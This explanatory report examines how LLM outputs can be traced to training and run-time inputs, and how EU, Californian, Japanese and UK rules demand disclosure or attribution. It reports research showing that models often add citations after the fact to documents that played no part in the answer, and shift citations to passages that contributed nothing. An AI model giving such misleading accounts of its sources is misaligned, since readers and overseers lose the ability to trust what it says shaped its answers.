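# Tracing the outputs of large language models to their inputs: what regulators ask for and what is technically feasible

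## What does it mean to trace an AI answer to its inputs?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generates text piece by piece, using numerical settings learned from a very large body of text. Chatbot answers often come with no indication of where they came from, or with links whose relation to the answer is unclear. Lawmakers, regulators, publishers and campaigners have been pressing AI companies for traceability, the ability to connect an output to the inputs it came from. AI companies tend to reply that such tracing is infeasible, while their critics tend to say that companies choose not to provide attribution. The two sides are often talking about different things, because an answer has more than one kind of input, and an input can be linked to an answer in more than one way.

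### How a model produces an answer

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any run of tokens it computes how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the run and starts again until the answer is complete. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, write this procedure as a product, which in slightly simplified notation is

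p(Y | C, X; θ) = p(y₁ | C, X; θ) × p(y₂ | C, X, y₁; θ) × …

Y is the answer, and y₁, y₂ and so on are its tokens. X is the user's question or instruction, C is any other text the software places alongside it, and θ stands for the model's settings.

Training data have no separate symbol in the formula and enter only through θ. In training, the developer runs a document through the model, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and adjusts the settings so that the real one becomes slightly more probable. After that, the document is no longer needed to run the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. That is about 140 tokens for each of the model's roughly 32 billion settings, and no setting belongs to any particular document.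 *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a brief from the open-licensing organisation Creative Commons, stresses that models do not draw directly on their training data once training is over. This correctly describes the mechanism, though models can still reproduce some training passages word for word.

Run-time inputs are everything in C and X: the prompt, hidden instructions from the company running the service, stored user data, tool results, and documents that the software fetches while answering (a technique called retrieval). These are present as text during the computation, so a company that logs them has a complete list of candidates, perhaps a few dozen items compared with billions in the training data. This is why Creative Commons considers a fetched news article easier to credit than a training document, though it notes that whatever the model adds to the article from its settings is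 still hard to attribute.

### Match, contribution and support

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that two research fields had been using the word "attribution" for separate techniques. People working on citations meant finding a source that supports a statement, which the paper calls corroborative attribution. People working on training data meant finding the examples that led the model to make the statement, which it calls contributive attribution.

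A source *supports* an output if the output follows from it, whether or not the model used the source. If a different model produced the same sentence, the same sources would support it.

A source *contributes* to an output if, without it, the output would have been different or less likely. For training data, the ideal test is to retrain the model without the source. Worledge and colleagues distinguish measuring how much the answer's probability shifts from checking whether its meaning changes. In their example, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the model retrained without a particular page answered "at least 3,000 kilometres", that page contributed to the original answer. If it answered "3,475,000 metres", the page did not contribute, because the meaning is the same. The paper uses the term only for training data, but *ContextCite* (2024) applies the idea to run-time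 text by deleting part of the prompt and observing how the answer changes, which takes far less computation than retraining.

An output *matches* an input if the same wording appears in both. Worledge and colleagues treat exact match as one form of corroboration, alongside paraphrase and logical entailment. This report treats it separately because a copied sentence can matter to its author even when it is false, and because common phrases often appear in two texts that have no other connection.

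### A warning about ibuprofen

Suppose a patient with a sore knee asks a clinic's chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen. The clinic's software sends the model the question, hidden instructions, a leaflet found by searching the clinic's files, and the patient's medication list, which includes the blood thinner warfarin. The chatbot replies that the patient should not take ibuprofen unless a doctor has agreed, because they take warfarin and ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely.

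This advice is standard. The British NHS's *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements* gives it in nearly those words, and *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions* puts the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding at nearly double when patients combine warfarin with a drug in ibuprofen's class. If thousands of pages in the model's training data carry the same warning, which input is "the source" of the chatbot's reply?

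| Input | Match | Contribution | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of training pages | Many share a phrase with the reply | Large together, close to nil for any one page | Yes, for each page that states the interaction |
| The retrieved leaflet | Yes, if the reply repeats its wording | Uncertain, since the model might have given the warning anyway | Yes, for the general warning |
| The patient's record | Only the word "warfarin" | Decisive | Only for the claim that this patient takes warfarin |

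The contribution column is difficult to fill in because the sources overlap. Without any one training page, the model would still learn the same fact from the others. Without the leaflet, it would still give the warning based on the training pages, and without the training pages, it might still give the warning based on the leaflet. Each source therefore scores near zero when removed alone, although together they account for the whole warning. Some methods divide the credit, for example by averaging over many different combinations of removed sources, but somebody has to choose the comparison before a source's contribution has a definite value.

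The leaflet's low score illustrates a real effect. Trinh and colleagues tested four methods for scoring run-time text on questions whose answers they could place in the context, in the model's settings, or in both. The scores depended on whether the settings already held the information. A score near zero could therefore mean that a passage was irrelevant, or that it was good evidence for an answer the model would have given anyway.

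The input that contributes most to the reply is a record that doesn't mention ibuprofen. If the word "warfarin" were missing from that record, the reply would probably be ordinary dosage advice. Splitting the reply into separate claims, as Worledge and colleagues recommend, helps show that the record supports "you take warfarin" and the leaflet supports "ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely". But a footnote to the leaflet would still leave out the record, which triggered the warning.

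### Where the links come apart

Experiments have shown most of these differences in working models. For matching, Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace, which finds training documents that contain stretches of an answer word for word. They warn users not to interpret these matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows that an exact match in the training data is not necessarily the cause of an output. The researchers trained a model and collected 50-token sequences that it could finish exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still finished about 40% of them, so for those sequences the exact copies in the original data were not needed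 to produce the output. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments had survived the deletion, and some sequences, such as counting, were predictable. When the researchers also removed partial overlaps, the figure fell to about 1%.

Resemblance also doesn't reliably show that a document supports an answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote thousands of fake encyclopedia articles and trained models on them. They also added decoys that keep an article's subject and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts needed to answer the test questions. A method that relies only on topic or phrasing should rank the decoys highly, even though they support nothing in the answer.

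Word overlap, though easy to compute, is also not a substitute for measuring a document's contribution. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, ran twelve scoring methods on seven models. Some methods scored documents by how training on them would change the model's settings, and others by the model's internal states, similarity of meaning or shared words. Agreement about which documents mattered was moderate among methods of the same type and low between types.

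Within the training data, too, the texts that support an answer can differ from those that contribute to it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for those behind a model's answers to factual prompts. To test a sentence's influence, they gave the model one more training step on it and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. A classical keyword search was best at finding sentences that state the fact, while a method based on changes to the model's settings was best at finding sentences that influenced the answer. Some influential texts never state the fact but reinforce looser expectations about names or about what sort of answer fits the question. The sentences that influenced the answer and those that state the fact became more alike as models and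 training sets grew, so the gap may be narrower in today's biggest systems than in the model they used, which had 8 billion settings.

In subliminal learning, training data contributes to an answer without matching or supporting it. Researchers instruct one model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a second model on those numbers, and it sometimes favours cats too, though the numbers contain nothing about cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting only a small add-on to the model. If so, the effect may be uncommon with other training methods.

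For the clinic's patient, the more likely problem is a citation that supports the answer but played no part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on it. A model can name Berlin as the capital of Germany from its training alone and then cite a document that happens to agree. The reader sees the same answer and citation whether or not the model used the document. In the 2024 experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, describe the same risk for a medical system that answers a question about drug interactions from its training and cites a document that only confirms the answer.

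Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a few matching words can draw a citation to a passage that supplied none of the answer. In one example, a model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of that answer into another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger passage was still available. Citations moved this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The models were small by current standards, so these rates may not carry over to commercial products.

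### Describing a dataset and tracing an output

In dataset-level disclosure, a company describes the data it trained a model on without linking that data to the model's outputs. Output-level tracing identifies the inputs behind a particular output. Laws and codes differ on which they call for. Japan's code for generative AI and the UK's rule for Google both go some way towards output-level tracing.

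*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) treats dataset-level attribution as a precondition for attributing single outputs. This must be true for training data, since nobody can search a collection whose contents the developer keeps secret. It is not true for run-time inputs, because the clinic can log the leaflet and the medication list without knowing anything about how another company trained the model.

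Even detailed disclosure has limits. Creative Commons observes that a list of millions of web addresses may be useful to other developers but incomprehensible to most users, and that a single address can hold an article by one author, comments by another and pictures from a third. In the clinic's case, a published list might include the NHS website. The NHS would learn that the developer had used its pages, and a researcher could look for gaps in the medical material. The patient would not learn why this warning appeared, and the disclosure would not include the medication list.

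### Who wants tracing, and for what

Wührl and colleagues conclude that no single form of attribution can serve everyone concerned, because people want such different things from it. Some outputs, such as "grass is green", need no attribution.

Rights holders need evidence of contribution or of a match, depending on their complaint. An author who wants payment whenever a book shapes an answer needs a measure of contribution. Worledge and colleagues add that this measure would have to find nearly every contributor and give the same result each time for the payments to be fair. An author who objects to copying needs a match, and also needs evidence of contribution to show that the model memorised the passage. Wührl and colleagues note that a blanket licence can pay creators without tracing whose work shaped which answer. Such a licence does little for a writer trying to build a reputation,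 because that depends on having one's name attached to the work.

Readers mostly need support for an answer's claims. Someone can check a medical or legal claim against one reliable document, preferably a primary source, whether or not the model used it.

People described in an output want to know where the data about them came from. A false statement about a named person might come from the training data or from a web page that the software fetched while answering, and the remedy depends on which. The company can stop fetching a page immediately, but removing a document's effect on the model's settings may require retraining. Worledge and colleagues include deletion requests under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, among the uses that need contribution, because the person has to know that the deleted data no longer affect the model's output.

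Someone affected by a decision most needs to see the run-time inputs. If the clinic's patient stopped taking warfarin last year and nobody updated the record, the warning is wrong for this patient even though the leaflet and the training pages are accurate. The mistake would show up only in the medication list.

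## What must developers disclose about training data?

The EU and California both require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, but neither requires the summary to name individual works. Several proposals would require more, and the strictest would require a list of every protected text, picture and recording used to train a model. Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her ink drawing of a heron. The drawing is on her own small website, and a large art-sharing site hosts a copy. What she could find out would depend heavily on which rule applied.

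### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the LLMs behind the main chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form with set questions for this summary. The form covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and developers who give their models away must also fill it in.

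How much a developer must reveal depends on where the data came from:

| Origin of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public data used for that medium; a general description of the rest |
| Datasets licensed from rights holders | Whether such licences exist, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
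| Websites the developer crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken |
| The developer's own users | Whether it trained on their data, and which services collected it |
| Other AI models | Names of the models that generated the data, if they are on the market; otherwise a description |

Developers report the size of their training data in one of three bands for each medium. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one developer in that band could have used 10,000 times as much text as another. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* argues that the EU's AI Office, the Commission body in charge of these rules, weakened proposals for precise figures on the size and make-up of datasets.

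The list of domains is the most specific item on the form. A developer that crawled a million domains would have to name 100,000 of them. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so the 1,000 limit applies once they have crawled more than 20,000. The illustrator's own website holds little content and would probably fall below either cut-off. The art-sharing site would probably make the list, but she couldn't tell from it whether the developer had taken her pictures or only some of the millions of others on the site.

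Her drawing could also have reached the model by a route the domain list doesn't cover. Developers list only the domains they crawled themselves or had crawled for them. Pages from someone else's collection, such as the free web archive Common Crawl, belong under public datasets, where developers need only name the collection. For domains missing from the list, the European Commission recommends but does not require that developers tell rights holders on request whether they trained on protected material from a given domain.

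The Commission considered requiring developers to list each work, but decided that such a list would go beyond the "summary" the Act requires. It also left run-time inputs, such as retrieved documents, out of the compulsory questions because Article 53(1)(d) refers only to training. In a footnote, the Commission acknowledges that retrieved documents may significantly influence outputs and matter to rights holders, and it invites developers to describe them voluntarily.

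The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form properly, but it will not investigate whether a particular work was in the data.

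### What developers have filed in Europe

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a recent example, dated the day before the model went on sale in the EU. GPT-6 Astra produces text, but OpenAI trained it on more than a billion images as well as more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The company names one public dataset, Common Crawl, and one crawler, GPTBot. The official form offers only "yes" and "no" for licences from rights holders, but OpenAI added a box marked "other", ticked it, and wrote that its partnerships may include access to archives.

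The form requires a list of domains, but OpenAI describes only kinds of website: academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-hosting services, community sites and regional portals. It gives no domain names or link to a list, so the illustrator cannot tell whether the art-sharing site is among the domains. The mention of Common Crawl doesn't help her much either, because OpenAI names it as a source of text and describes image datasets only in general terms. The most useful detail on the form may be the name of OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot. She can search her own website's logs for its visits and block it in future, though a visit doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on what the crawler fetched.

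OpenAI is not unusual in this. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searched for every public summary as enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most of those that used Common Crawl did not give the version. Common Crawl publishes dated snapshots, so anyone who knows which one a developer used can look up what was in it. Some companies, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. The group found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax.

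The lab's grades, mostly C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness, are its own preliminary judgement. Its count of 20 missing summaries depends on which releases are treated as separate models. The missing domain names are harder to dispute, because the form explicitly requires them. Much of the current vagueness in Europe therefore comes from how companies have filled in the form, and enforcement could reduce it without changing the law.

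### California's twelve items

California's Assembly Bill 2013, usually called AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, and it also binds companies that substantially modify someone else's model. Under California's *Civil Code section 3111*, where the law now stands, developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites, covering at least twelve items:

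- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a range
- the types of data
- whether any of the data are under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or processing, and its purpose
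- when the data were collected
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated artificially

Five of these are yes-or-no questions. The list doesn't include the domain names or crawler names that the EU asks for, though "sources or owners" could be read to require extensive detail. The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, but Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) points to the state's Unfair Competition Law as a possible means of enforcement.

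Companies have read the duty narrowly. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* runs to about 250 words and covers all of the company's systems. It lists the sources as publicly available data, data accessed through partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the quantity as "trillions of tokens" and states that the data "may be protected by copyright". Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) addresses the twelve items one by one, but describes its sources only as publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to model their summaries on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which many had been waiting to see.

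Disclosures can be unclear even about simple facts, such as when data collection began. OpenAI's California summary gives a start date of about 2018. Its European summary for GPT-6 Astra gives about March 2013 for crawled data, more than two years before the company was founded. OpenAI doesn't explain the earlier date, which may refer to the age of the pages or to an archive that someone else had crawled.

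*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) also uses the case of an illustrator, and concludes that a Californian summary may give her a dataset source and a collection period to check. She would learn less from OpenAI's summary. She could have guessed without it that the company uses public images and that some of them may be under copyright.

### xAI's challenge

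Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued to block the law days before it took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It mainly argues that California is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and also that the law is too vague for a company to know what it must publish.

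Federal judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which states may regulate more freely than political speech. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

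xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. The disclosure duty stays in force meanwhile, and the appeal concerns only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so the constitutional question will go on after the ruling.

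Much depends on how strict a test the judges apply. xAI wants the strictest, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Judge Bernal used an intermediate test. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California argues that its law deals with facts that help customers choose between products, which is "classic commercial speech". The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief from a free-speech centre at Columbia University that supports a relaxed test for laws that provide accurate information about products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the ruling could undermine other disclosure laws even if xAI loses. This could happen, for example, if California won under a test that more demanding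 laws would fail.

California's lawyers answer the vagueness argument partly by stressing that the law asks only for high-level descriptions. This makes it harder for the state to tell OpenAI that 250 words are too few.

### Proposals for work-by-work disclosure

The broadest proposal is the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution adopted on 10 March by 460 votes to 71. It envisages "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". The requirement would also apply, with adjustments, to content used for retrieval. Because retrieval involves constant crawling, companies would also have to keep detailed records of what they crawl and identify their crawlers to website operators. An intermediary such as the EU's Intellectual Property Office could notify rights holders that a developer had used their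 work. A company that failed to comply would be presumed to have used the work in question.

With such a list, the illustrator could in principle get a definite answer, but the list would be enormous. Copyright arises automatically, without registration, as the resolution notes, so nearly every recent drawing, photograph, article and forum post is protected unless it is too slight to count as an original work. An itemised list of protected content would come close to an inventory of the whole training set. A search for the illustrator's name could also miss the heron, because it might be listed under a meaningless file name or the name of someone who had reposted it.

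The resolution is not binding, because the Commission normally proposes EU laws. Its call for an itemised list appears only in the preamble. The numbered paragraph addressed to the Commission contains a less specific request for "transparency and source documentation" on protected works, and for further work on the existing template.

The European Commission's written reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, points to the template, the AI Office's enforcement powers and the voluntary answers to rights holders. It undertakes to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" that would help rights holders obtain information, but does not promise an itemised list. The Commission is also finishing a study of a registry in which rights holders could record that they don't want their works used, with digital fingerprints to identify the works. A registry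 would let the illustrator refuse future training, but it would not tell her about training that had already happened.

Most American bills would instead let copyright owners ask about particular works. California's AB 412, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, would require developers to tell copyright owners who ask whether their material was in the training data. The original text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would have let an owner who didn't get the required list or notice sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. Legislators amended the bill several times that spring. The Assembly passed it in June, and the Senate postponed it to 2026.

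Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that an OpenAI representative told a legislative panel that December not to require such answers. He cited the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders, including its contract with the Associated Press. That is a weak reason for the illustrator, who learns nothing about her drawing from a deal with a news agency.

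Two bills in the US Congress would create similar rights nationally. The TRAIN Act, reintroduced in the Senate in July 2025, would let copyright owners who believe in good faith that a developer trained on their work obtain a subpoena from a federal court clerk. The developer would then have to hand over copies or records identifying which of the owner's works it had used. The CLEAR Act, introduced in February 2026, would require developers to file a notice with the US Copyright Office before releasing a model, including a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in its training data. The illustrator would need some reason for suspicion to use the TRAIN Act, but under the CLEAR Act she could start with the filed notice. New York's AB 8595 is limited to journalism, so it would help her only if a news publisher had printed the drawing.

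The time to pass these bills is short or has already run out. California's deadline for passing bills from the 2025–26 session was 31 August 2026, New York's session ends with the year, and the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors of a bill that misses its deadline have to introduce it again. On 30 November 2026, Popular AI was still pointing Californian illustrators to AB 2013 summaries for leads, which suggests that AB 412 had not given them a right to an answer.

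The UK does not require a training data summary like the EU's or California's. During the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the House of Lords voted repeatedly to require developers to disclose the copyright works they use, and the government had the requirement removed each time. The Act instead required ministers to report on copyright and AI. In their March 2026 report, ministers withdrew the government's earlier preference for letting developers train on copyright works unless the owner opts out. They favoured working out good practice on disclosure with industry over legislating immediately. The illustrator would have to rely on what companies publish for the EU and California.

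### What a complete list would leave open

If the illustrator gets a complete and honest list that includes her heron drawing, and her complaint is that the developer copied it for training without permission, the entry may be all the evidence of copying she needs. A list of works would suit that kind of dispute fairly well, but it would be badly suited to a dispute about outputs. Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that disclosure rules often fall short of their aims because policymakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosure work.

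A list of training data is the same for every picture a model produces, so it can't show which works influenced a particular one. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a heron in ink and gets a picture much like an artist's drawing. The artist can learn from the list that her drawing is among perhaps a billion training images, but not whether it influenced that picture.

Comparing the two pictures by eye would not answer the question either. The training set probably contains thousands of pictures of herons, many of them standing on one leg in reeds, and the model might have produced the same picture without training on hers. The clinic's ibuprofen warning raised the same problem.

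The heron's absence from the list doesn't quite rule out a connection. A cropped or recoloured copy could stand in for the original, as near-duplicates did in the retraining experiment on text. Her drawing could also have had an effect through an older model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on material generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and a work that shaped one of those models might influence Astra without appearing in Astra's own training data. The EU form partly allows for this by having developers name the earlier models and link to their summaries, where summaries exist.

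The likeness might also have nothing to do with training. The user could have uploaded the illustrator's drawing and told the model to imitate it, or the software could have fetched it from the art-sharing site a few seconds earlier. The crawling records that the European Parliament wants might show that a company's crawler visited the site that day, but not that the heron drawing was given to the model for this request, unless the company also logged what it gave the model each time.

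## Which rules ask for the sources of a particular output?

Japan, the UK and the EU each have a rule under which someone can point to an output, such as a picture or a false statement about a person, and expect some account of where it came from. Japan's rule is voluntary, the UK's binds only Google, and the EU's covers only information about people. In Japan the user has to connect the output to an input, and in the UK Google has to. In the EU it is unclear how far anyone must do so.

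### Japan's question about a web address

On 25 August 2026 the Japanese government adopted a code on generative AI and intellectual property. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* reports that the code is not legally binding and covers foreign companies offering AI in Japan as well as domestic ones. The Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* uses a "comply or explain" method taken from corporate governance codes. A company that accepts the code either follows each principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so. The Cabinet Office keeps a public list of companies that have sent in a statement, but it does not review the statements or answer outsiders' questions about them.

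Principle 3 is for people who have made something with an AI service. Suppose a café owner asks an image generator for a heron in ink to print on her menus, and later sees the illustrator's drawing on the art-sharing site. She may ask the company whether that web address was in the data it used for training, validation or other purposes. Her request must include:

- the picture she generated and the prompt she used
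- the address where she found the similar drawing, and why she is asking about it
- what she wants the answer for
- a promise to use the answer for nothing else, and never in litigation, mediation or other dispute resolution

The company then looks up the address. In the Cabinet Office's example, which also involves an image generator, the company checks only the domain, the part of the address that identifies the website. The café owner would learn whether the developer had crawled the art-sharing site or obtained its contents from a supplier. If the service's operator uses another company's model and cannot find this out, it gives her the name of the model's developer.

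Her picture and prompt play no part in this check. The code requires them as proof that she uses the service, and the answer would be the same for any other picture and prompt. The reply is therefore a fact about the dataset, even though an output prompted the request. The café owner made the only comparison involving the output herself, when she found that the illustrator's heron resembled it. If she hadn't come across that drawing, she couldn't have asked the company what her picture resembled, because a footnote to Principle 3 rules out questions about similar content anywhere other than at the address she supplies.

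Attribution under the code therefore consists of looking up a website, and how much she learns depends on which website it is. As with the EU's domain lists, she learns little about any one picture from a "yes" for the art-sharing site. She would learn more from a "yes" for the illustrator's own small website, because most of what is there is the illustrator's work. If the answer for the small website were "no", the developer might still have found the copy on the larger one.

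Looking up whether a work was in the training data may be useful in Japan, even though the lookup can't show whether the work influenced an output. Copyright infringement there requires both similarity to an earlier work and reliance on it. In 2024 Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs took the view that reliance can normally be presumed if the earlier work was in the model's training data, even if the user had never seen it. A café owner deciding whether to print her menus would want to know whether that presumption might apply. Under the agency's approach, she may be at risk even if nobody has shown that the drawing influenced her picture.

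### Rights holders and the ways out

The illustrator would use Principle 2, which lets people ask about a web address if they are in legal proceedings to protect their rights or are preparing to start them. Their lawyers may ask on their behalf. She has to show that she qualifies, state her purpose and give specific grounds, but she does not have to supply a prompt, which she would rarely know. Unlike the café owner, she may use the answer in court if she has stated that purpose.

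The illustrator could also generate a heron herself and ask under Principle 3, since nothing in its wording excludes rights holders, but she would have to promise not to use the answer in any dispute. Under either principle, she gets an answer only about the address she names, and the company need not search its data for her drawing. If the website is small, this is still likely to tell her more than the EU's published domain lists, which cover only the largest sources.

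A company that accepts the code can still limit or refuse requests. It need only check information that it can easily access and verify. It does not have to reveal trade secrets, although the Cabinet Office expects it to consider the request sincerely and consult the requester first. It may charge a fee or limit the number of requests, as long as this doesn't discourage people from asking. If it gives grounds for saying that disclosure is technically impossible, this counts as an explanation under the code. But it can't simply reply that it has no process for such requests yet, or point to terms of service that exclude such requests without explaining why it wrote the terms that way.

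A developer that ran its own crawler and kept the records would struggle to show that checking a domain is impossible. Principle 1 of the code also asks developers to keep training logs for a certain period, which makes the claim harder to defend. The claim would be more believable from a company that had bought a dataset without the original web addresses. No official will judge such claims, however. The Cabinet Office expects the market to reward companies that handle requests well, and it reminds rights holders that they can ask a court to order the production of documents.

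Principle 1 mostly asks for general disclosures like those in the EU and California. It also has an item on traceability "to the extent technically feasible and reasonable", which concerns decisions that people make while developing, providing or using the system, not the sources of its outputs. In a companion document of sample answers, *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, the Cabinet Office suggests that a company could meet this item by recording its model evaluation logs and keeping them for a set period. Those logs would not identify the sources of the café owner's heron.

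The code also leaves out some systems. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that a clinic set up to answer patients solely from the clinic's own data, or a system that almost never produces anything resembling a creative work. The drafters were thinking of pictures, songs and stories, where a resemblance is often noticeable. A patient who wants to know where a medical warning came from is unlikely to be able to give the web address of a suspected source.

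### The UK's attribution duty for Google

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct in that market. It imposed the first on 3 June 2026. Paragraph 8 of the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to take "reasonable steps" to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in its AI search features. Google must also give users a clear way to reach that content. The main features are AI Overviews, generated summaries shown with search results, and AI Mode, a conversational form of search.

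The duty took effect on 3 December 2026 and runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes it. It applies to answers that Google shows to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Anyone who makes content available on the web counts as a publisher, including the illustrator and the BBC. Google must include attribution in the answer, without anyone having to request it or supply an address. Breaking the rule can cost Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

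Whether an attribution is accurate depends on whether it must show pages that support the answer or the pages that shaped it. Suppose someone in Leeds asks Google whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin. Google's software fetches twelve pages, ten of which carry the standard warning, and the overview repeats the warning with links to three of the ten. Any of the ten would support the statement. But if the links must show which pages shaped the answer, they could be the wrong ones, and a pharmacy whose page was left out might have grounds to complain.

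The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), gives two reasons for the duty. The CMA wants users to be able to test whether a response is true, for which a supporting page is enough. It also wants them to understand "what sources informed" the response, which is closer to contribution. Paragraph 8 does not specify which of these aims attribution must serve. It also allows Google to weigh attribution against the user's experience, the look of the page and the diversity of sources, so Google could reasonably defend showing three links instead of ten.

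### Why the CMA dropped "significant contribution"

The CMA's January 2026 consultation draft of the guidance had referred to content that makes a "significant contribution" to a response. Google objected that it is inherently difficult to determine which content does so. It warned that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources, which would make search worse and damage users' trust. It also argued that an attribution rule was unnecessary because it already had good reason to credit its sources, and that the proposed rule might reduce clicks to publishers. Many publishers, by contrast, wanted the CMA to require prominent attribution or set a minimum standard.

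The CMA kept the duty but removed the phrase. Its reasons were that the phrase was ambiguous and that it is technically challenging to identify which sources contribute significantly to a given response.

The ambiguity affects which sources would count. The ten pages overlap, as the clinic's sources did, so a demanding threshold could leave the answer with no sources. A lenient one could include all ten, along with pages that affected only a word or two, which is the outcome Google feared.

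The CMA's consultation paper, *Publisher conduct requirement*, reports Google's statement that the models behind AI Overviews learn to follow the retrieved snippets and links closely. The likely contributors to an answer are therefore mostly pages that the software has just fetched. An engineer can remove these pages and compare the answers, as *ContextCite* does with text in a prompt, but doing so for every search would multiply the cost. OpenAttribution develops open-source tools to measure how content contributes to AI outputs. Its submission to the consultation, *CMA Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), offers these tools as evidence that the group's proposals are technically feasible, but acknowledges that the tools are at an early stage.

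So Google's objection was more convincing as a complaint that the legal test was undefined than as proof that nobody can measure contribution. The CMA could have written a narrower requirement, such as listing every page whose text the software placed in the prompt. That would have avoided the need to measure influence, but it might have produced the long list of links that Google warned about.

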